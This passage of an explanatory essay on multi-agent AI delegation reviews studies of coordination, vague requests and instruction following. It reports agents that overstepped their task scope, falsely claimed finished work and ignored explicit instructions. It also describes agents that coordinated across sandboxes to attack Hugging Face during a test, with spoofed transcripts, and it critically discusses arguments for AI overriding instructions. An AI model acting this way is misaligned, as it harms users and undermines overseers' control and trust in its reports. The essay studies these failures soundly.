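In one of the broken promises, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent's partner had relied on the promise and couldn't verify it because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents exchange things their partners can verify, such as the exact form of a function. Successful pairs sometimes did something similar by agreeing on exact line ranges or having both agents confirm who would do what.

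A later study, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding but excluded 183 of the original benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If nobody could complete those tasks, they would have lowered the scores of both pairs and single agents, but the ratio between the scores could still be about right. On 47 of the remaining tasks, *Relic* compared arrangements that all used the same model. One agent alone completed 26 tasks, and two peers working as in the original benchmark again completed fewer.

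Two agents using Relic, the system built by Du and colleagues, completed 28 tasks. They could propose rules after running into problems, and once the team approved a rule, software helped apply it. In another project, for example, a team adopted a rule that an author and a reviewer must check any interface change against a written specification and current tests. Such a rule would have suited the date job because it limits what agents can merge without telling them how to write the code. The pair completed only two more tasks than one agent, too few to show that it was better, but the result suggests that rules of this kind can remove most of the loss from working together.

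Du and colleagues also tested whether rules help agents that did not write them. New agents on a new project scored 25.4 per cent for correct program behaviour without the rules, 34.6 per cent when they could read the rules, and 41.2 per cent when software also applied them. This supports the earlier argument for enforcing bounds with software, although reading the rules alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

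More detailed specifications may not by themselves remove the loss from splitting work among agents. *The Specification Gap* (2026) gave coding agents specifications with varying levels of detail. As the detail decreased, a single Claude Sonnet agent's score fell from about 88 to 55 per cent. Agents that split the work scored about 31.5 points lower than the single agent on average, and the gap stayed between 29.5 and 34.8 points at every level of detail. A fuller specification helped the agents do their own parts, but they still had trouble making the parts fit together.

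### How errors spread

A central coordinator might also catch one agent's mistake before it affects the rest of the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, MIT and Google DeepMind, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked in parallel and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that checked the answers, decentralised teams debated as peers, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some peer discussion. The researchers tested nine models on six sets of tasks, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

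| Arrangement | Average success | Error amplification in records of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column estimate how much extra work resulted when agents failed to coordinate, based on the tokens they used. They do not mean that independent agents produced 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues compared the shares of tasks that failed, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed 63.0 per cent of the time and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. Once the researchers allowed for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

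The results for independent teams are also poor evidence about discretion, because nobody compared the agents' answers and the results may show only that work needs checking. Decentralised teams had no lead agent, but their members checked each other's work through debate, and they did slightly better on average than centralised teams. Centralised teams had a clearer advantage in keeping track of information, leaving out a fact they had already established in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent teams.

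The type of task mattered far more than the average differences between teams. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, because different agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the same kind of team scored 50.3 per cent lower than a single agent, and every other kind of team also scored lower. One team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do the whole task in three steps. These results fit the economic argument that a coordinator's value depends on the work, and suggest that some work should not be split at all.

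The small token budget limits how far these results apply. Trials averaged about 4,800 tokens, so each agent in a team of several could do very little computation. A team with a larger budget, like Anthropic's research system, might lose less by coordinating.

### Do stronger models gain more from freedom?

Dochkina argues that strong models do better when they choose their own roles, while weaker ones need structure. The direct evidence comes from two models working in teams of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed, a gain of 3.5 per cent. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6 per cent. Dochkina does not report a significance test for either difference, and two models are too few to establish a capability threshold.

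In the fixed-order test, GLM-5 also scored higher when it chose its own roles (0.800) than under a coordinator (0.713). This gain of 12.2 per cent was nearly as large as Claude's 14.1 per cent. Perhaps the weaker model could use its freedom well when it could read finished work. If so, a principal who wants to give a weaker model more discretion could first improve the information it can see.

In Rachmut and colleagues' experiment, the strongest model also gained from guidance, and it made the best use of partial instructions. This counts against the idea that better models should always get looser briefs. It doesn't contradict Dochkina, who varied roles rather than knowledge of the method.

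*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested newer models. The agents could use a shared store of notes, but the researchers did not tell them to coordinate through it. The results did not follow the strength of the models:

| Model | Runs in which agents coordinated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 |
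| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 |

In the main study, most agents read the store, and they differed mainly in whether they wrote to it. Differences in generation and effort settings confound the comparison between the Claude models. Even so, OpenAI's smallest model coordinated in most of its runs, while a much larger Google model never did. No team in the main study succeeded at the joint task without coordinating, so an agent that works well alone may fail in a team simply because it doesn't leave notes for others.

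Tests of coding teams don't show that better models solve the problem either. In *The Specification Gap*, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 32.3 points from splitting the work, and the more capable Sonnet lost almost as much.

Stronger models may instead make some teams unnecessary. The best-supported result in Kim and colleagues' study is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. They put the turning point at a success rate of about 45 per cent, though its exact position probably depends on their small budgets. As models improve, single agents will pass that point, wherever it lies, on more tasks. A principal who gets a better model should first check whether one agent can now do the whole job. If the job still needs a team, it makes sense to test the team again before loosening its instructions.

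### Tasks with a settled goal

In the three experiments that varied freedom most directly, the agents knew what they had to achieve, and none of the experiments varied how an agent might interpret the principal's goal. Rachmut and colleagues varied how much of the method they gave each team, but gave every team the same definition of a correct colouring or matching. Dochkina changed who chose the roles and what the agents could see. Peng and colleagues changed the size of the pieces and who handled them, but kept the questions and correct answers the same.

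These experiments are therefore most useful for deciding how to divide work and how much of a method to supply. They are much less useful for predicting deviation, because an agent colouring a network has no archive to rewrite and no reason to wonder whether the principal would want it rewritten. If it does the task badly, the result is a clash that the researchers can count.

*The Specification Gap* comes closer to that problem, since a less detailed specification can leave open what the code should do. But it scored the agents on their finished code, so a principal can't tell from a low score whether an agent misunderstood the goal, guessed at a missing detail or wrote bad code. To learn about deviation, researchers have to leave the goal itself unclear, or let the agent encounter something its brief didn't cover, and record what it does next.

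## How agents use the room they are given

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote increasingly vague requests for the same job and recorded what coding agents did with them. The 69 tasks are routine chores in running software, such as deleting an old branch of a program's code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each task has one correct action on one object, and the researchers modelled each on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

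Ji and colleagues wrote every request in 32 versions, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target (the object the agent should act on), and two settings. They call the first factor "intent clarity", by which they mean how clear the request is about the operation the user wants, not the reason for it. For the target, the clearest versions name a single object, while vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one", which could fit several. The setting is either contained or a shared system, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording.

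### Guessing instead of asking

The researchers tested three models in OpenCode, a harness (the program that runs a model's tool calls). They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex harness. With nobody confirming their actions, the agents acted in 48 to 83 per cent of runs, depending on the model and harness. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of those runs, or 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, they changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both.

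Each cell below gives two results, the first for the clearest requests and the second for the vaguest. In the last row, the first is for contained settings and the second for shared ones.

| What varied | Agent acted | Correct, when it acted | Wrong object, when it acted | Too broad, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
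| Clarity of the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Reach of a mistake | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

An unclear target did much more harm than an unclear action. An agent can often work out what the user wants done with a named object, but when several objects fit, the request gives no way to choose between them, and the agents picked whichever looked most plausible. This result follows partly from the design, because acting on an unidentified object is always a guess. But the agents didn't have to act, and they still did in 59.5 per cent of runs with the vaguest targets.

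The last row is harder to excuse, because the agents were almost as likely to act on shared systems as in contained settings. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has understood the request correctly, *L* the harm if it hasn't, and *q* the burden of asking. The agent should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *q*. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure which file to delete, and a question would take 10 minutes. If a mistake on a test machine would waste 20 minutes, the expected loss is 4 minutes and the agent should go ahead. If a mistake on a live system would waste 500 minutes, the expected loss is 100 minutes and it should ask. Ji and colleagues varied the type of setting at only two levels, so this is a weaker test than the other two, but none of the five combinations responded much.

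Shared systems also made it easier for agents to do more than a task required. Agents did so in 59.8 per cent of runs on tasks that control deployment and traffic and 77.2 per cent on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with 14.4 to 37.6 per cent on the other seven kinds of task. Deleting one file usually affects only that file, but silencing one alert may mean editing settings that control many alerts. The library's date function carried the same risk. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in such tasks, though they treat the infrastructure figures as a trend rather than a precise estimate.

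Giving agents an easy way to ask questions may not be enough to reduce oversteps. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 10.5 per cent of runs in OpenCode and 31.8 per cent in Codex. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they didn't test the tool separately. Oversteps stayed about the same, at 32.2 per cent in OpenCode and 32.6 per cent in Codex. Correct results were less common in Codex (15.5 per cent, against 25.3 in OpenCode), as were runs that ended with only a plan or a trial run (18.6 per cent, against 25.7). Asking reduces oversteps only when the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong. Judging by these totals, the extra questions mostly replaced correct actions and inconclusive stops.

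Agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but not always as the action became less clear. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 63.1 per cent of runs at the third level of vagueness about the action, but in only 49.6 per cent at the vaguest level. The researchers attribute this to the agent having an obvious question, "Which one?", when there are several possible targets, but nothing specific to ask about when the purpose is vague. A bare goal such as "Get rid of the ambiguous dates in our software" may therefore prompt fewer questions than it should.

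DeepSeek-v4, the most active agent, asked in only 1.7 per cent of runs. It had the highest rate of correct results, at 36.8 per cent, but it also overstepped in 46.3 per cent of runs, more than any other combination. A principal who checked only whether the requested work was completed would probably prefer it and miss how often it overstepped.

These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and some of their oversteps may have been defensible choices that the scoring didn't allow. The researchers classified questions from each agent's final message, so they didn't measure what the agent would have done with an answer. Still, the experiment suggests that naming the object is the detail worth adding to a brief. It helped more than describing the action clearly, and it doesn't dictate the agent's steps. In the date job, "new invoices and reports" would have protected the archive and still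 let the agent choose its method.

### When the agent already had instructions

Agents can also deviate from clear instructions. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A language model searched the posts for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which it sorted into 23 categories. Seven of the categories appear below.

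| What the agent did | Share of the 6,623 reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Violated an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Reported doing something it hadn't done | 10.3% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

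These percentages don't measure how often agents fail, because people tend to post about experiences that annoy or surprise them. Mittal and colleagues checked this by describing failures to 73 experienced users and asking which they had encountered. How common a category was on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of those users had experienced it, though each category got only 14 to 17 ratings.

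The reports show that writing an instruction down isn't always enough. In 13.0 per cent of the failures, the agent violated an explicit instruction. In another 11.5 per cent, it departed from a course that the user had agreed to or could reasonably expect. More detailed instructions might have clarified some of those expectations, but they would have done little where agents ignored the instructions they had. They might have helped more in the 7.5 per cent of failures in which an agent went beyond the task, if the user hadn't said where the task ended.

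Adherence failures, which include violated instructions and departures from the agreed course, fell from about 31 to 21 per cent of reported failures over the 18 months. Models may have become better at following instructions, but the share could also have fallen because people reported more failures of other kinds. Complaints about wasted time and resources did rise, and the researchers suggest that users may have started delegating larger jobs as models improved.

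The survey also found that people considered needless questions one of the least serious failures. They rated bypassing security controls as the most serious, and thought that more serious failures would generally be harder to notice. They considered taking a consequential step without asking both serious and hard to notice. These ratings support tolerating some unnecessary questions, although a person who gets too many may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of its permission requests.

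After a failure, users most often changed their instructions, and these changes made up 36 per cent of the longer-term fixes they described. When an agent had exceeded its authority, users tended to change its permissions instead.

### How many instructions an agent can follow

A principal who adds a rule after every failure eventually has a long list of rules. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. With 500 instructions, the best models followed 68 per cent. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same reports and found a similar decline. Every model followed at least 92 per cent of the instructions when there were 10, but between 7 and 69 per cent when there were 500.

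That result is largely out of date for newer models. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 blog post by Arize, repeated the test and found that current models could include all 500 words. GPT 5.5 generally included 99 per cent of the required words on lists of up to 5,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring agents and hasn't published a full paper on the test. Including a word is also much simpler than deciding whether a change might break an invoice. Even at 99 per cent, a model given 5,000 instructions would miss 50, which matters if one of them protects the archive.

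*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a stricter measure, the share of answers that obeyed every rule. Five models wrote short essays under rules about length, paragraphs, and required and forbidden words.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
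| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Unless a model follows each rule perfectly, its chance of obeying all of them falls as rules are added. If it follows each rule with probability *r*, and one failure doesn't affect another, it obeys all *n* rules with probability *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. At *r* = 0.99, that is about 90 per cent for 10 rules and 45 per cent for 80. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that failures in 15 models compounded in almost this way.

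Sonnet's results fell faster. Its score with 10 rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, it should have obeyed all 40 rules in about 77 per cent of answers, but it did so in only 23.8 per cent. So it must have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew, even though most of the added rules were simple rules about words. One reason may be that rules interfere with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested up to ten instructions at once and found that tension between them was an important cause of the decline. For example, having to include many specific words makes it harder to keep an essay within a length limit. Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed, and a coding brief may contain fewer conflicts than his essays.

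A long file doesn't necessarily make a single rule less effective. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to start every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. Over 1,650 sessions, he varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, changed the rule's position, and sometimes added a conflicting instruction in another file. None of these changes detectably affected whether the agent added the comment. Most of a longer file was background to this one simple rule, whereas Eliav's models had to satisfy every rule in the same essay.

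McMillan found that compliance fell during a session. Each additional function was associated with about 5.6 per cent lower odds of including the comment, though the decline was uneven and he noticed it only while analysing the data. If this pattern holds, repeating a rule during a long job may help more than shortening the original brief.

Agents may also follow some kinds of instruction more reliably than others. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments in which models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while working on another task. Compliance fell by 2 to 21 per cent overall, and by up to 50 per cent for actions required at the end of the answer, but hardly fell for prohibitions. If the same holds for agents, an agent on a long job may be more likely to obey a prohibition such as "Leave stored records as they are" than to remember a step at the end. A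 principal who needs near certainty about either should still enforce it with software or check it separately.

### Deviating as a group

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside researchers learned. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a post with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are meant to isolate each program.

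According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring software worked. The billing agent would have a milder form of the same problem if its principal judged it only by its tests.

Better communication would have prevented clashes in the date job and in many of the experiments on coding teams, but here it helped agents deviate together. A principal therefore needs to limit how agents communicate as well as what each may do alone. The break-in would also be hard to blame on a missing line in a brief, because no reasonable reading of a cybersecurity test includes attacking an outside company.

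The incident also weakens the argument that principals can rely on complete records of what agents do. According to Noze's summary, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The investigation was short and depended on access that OpenAI provided. METR says OpenAI redacted no information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Why copies can make the same mistake

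Agents can deviate in the same way without exchanging any messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share a weakness and fail on the same input. Copies of one model share their training, so an ambiguous phrase may mislead all of them. Randomness in text generation makes the copies differ somewhat, but it doesn't remove what they learned in training.

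This makes agreement between copies weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of three agents misreads 10 per cent of briefs. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same brief only once in a thousand times. Now suppose each agent still misreads 10 per cent, but half of those briefs contain a phrase that misleads every copy, and the other errors are independent. All three then misread the same brief about 5 per cent of the time, or 50 times as often. Adding more copies won't bring the rate below 5 per cent, because the phrase misleads them too.

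A reviewing agent can therefore make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. If a billing agent takes "Get rid of the ambiguous dates" to include the archive, a copy reviewing its work may do the same and approve the damage. A different model should help if the two models' errors differ. But any model can be misled if it receives only the first agent's account of the job, so the reviewer should also see the original request and the actual changes.

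Reid and colleagues distinguish between copies of an agent separately making the same mistake and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Having each reviewer record a view before reading the others' would reduce conformity but wouldn't stop copies from making the same mistake separately. Their report analyses risks and doesn't measure how often either failure happens.

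### Refusing, asking and acting without permission

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that a good AI teammate should sometimes depart from its instructions. Her main example is a guide dog whose handler tells it to cross a road while a car is approaching. The dog should refuse to move, because the handler wants to reach the other side safely.

Mirsky describes a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone. Applied to the billing agent, it would work as follows:

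1. The agent keeps the standing goals in mind, including that customers must receive correct invoices.
2. It identifies the immediate request, which is to update the invoice tests for the new date format.
3. It infers the plan behind the request, in which the library changes the dates and everything else works as before.
4. It checks the plan against the goals and discovers that the new format would break the invoice numbers.
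5. It decides how to respond, by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the instruction.

An agent that has inferred the plan can object before an individual instruction becomes dangerous. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot's handler requests a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing the handler can't use safely. The robot can turn now and refuse later, or suggest a better route straight away. Similarly, the billing agent could update its tests without harm, but it would be more useful to warn the lead agent before the new date format went live.

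The possible responses in the fifth step need different amounts of authority. An agent that refuses leaves its part undone, which is relatively safe when a delay does little harm, such as keeping the company's old date format for another day. An agent that asks leaves the decision with the principal, but somebody has to be available to answer. An agent that acts on its own reading takes the most risk, because it replaces the principal's decision with its own. If the billing agent repairs the invoice numbers without permission, it may be right, or it may interfere with a new numbering scheme the finance department has planned.

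Ji and colleagues' results suggest that agents don't yet separate these responses well. Agents refused outright in at most 2.5 per cent of runs in any combination. The tasks were legitimate, so agents had little reason to refuse them, but they often had good reason to ask first. Agents that went ahead on a vague request chose one of several possible meanings. This wasn't intelligent disobedience, because they had no evidence that the principal's plan would fail.

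One of Mirsky's examples shows how easily a justified override can become an unjustified one. She imagines a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But a lawyer may have dismissed it because the unusual wording was deliberate and reflected what the parties agreed, which the checker has no information about. An override is easier to defend when the agent has found a fact that the principal hasn't seen, such as the approaching car, than when the principal has already considered the point and disagreed.

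Mirsky also gives reasons to limit when agents disobey. Someone might exploit an agent's ability to override instructions by getting it to override its own safeguards. Disobedience also makes it harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong, and people may lose trust in an agent that contradicts them even if the outcome is good. She would begin with agents that fully share their teammates' aims, work within clearly defined boundaries and remain under human designers' ultimate control.

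Assuming shared aims leaves out the hardest cases. A biased agent may sincerely believe that an override serves the larger goal when it mainly serves the agent's bias. Mirsky suggests that a warehouse robot might leave its fenced area during a fire to move explosive materials to safety. But an agent that may leave its bounds whenever it thinks it has a good enough reason has no firm bounds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone beyond the isolation meant to contain them.

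A principal can accept much of Mirsky's argument without giving agents a general right to override. Agents could always be allowed to pause and explain a problem, but could take wider action only if the principal had authorised it for that kind of emergency. The company in the date job could let any agent stop invoices from going out, but require a person to approve changes to invoices that customers already have.
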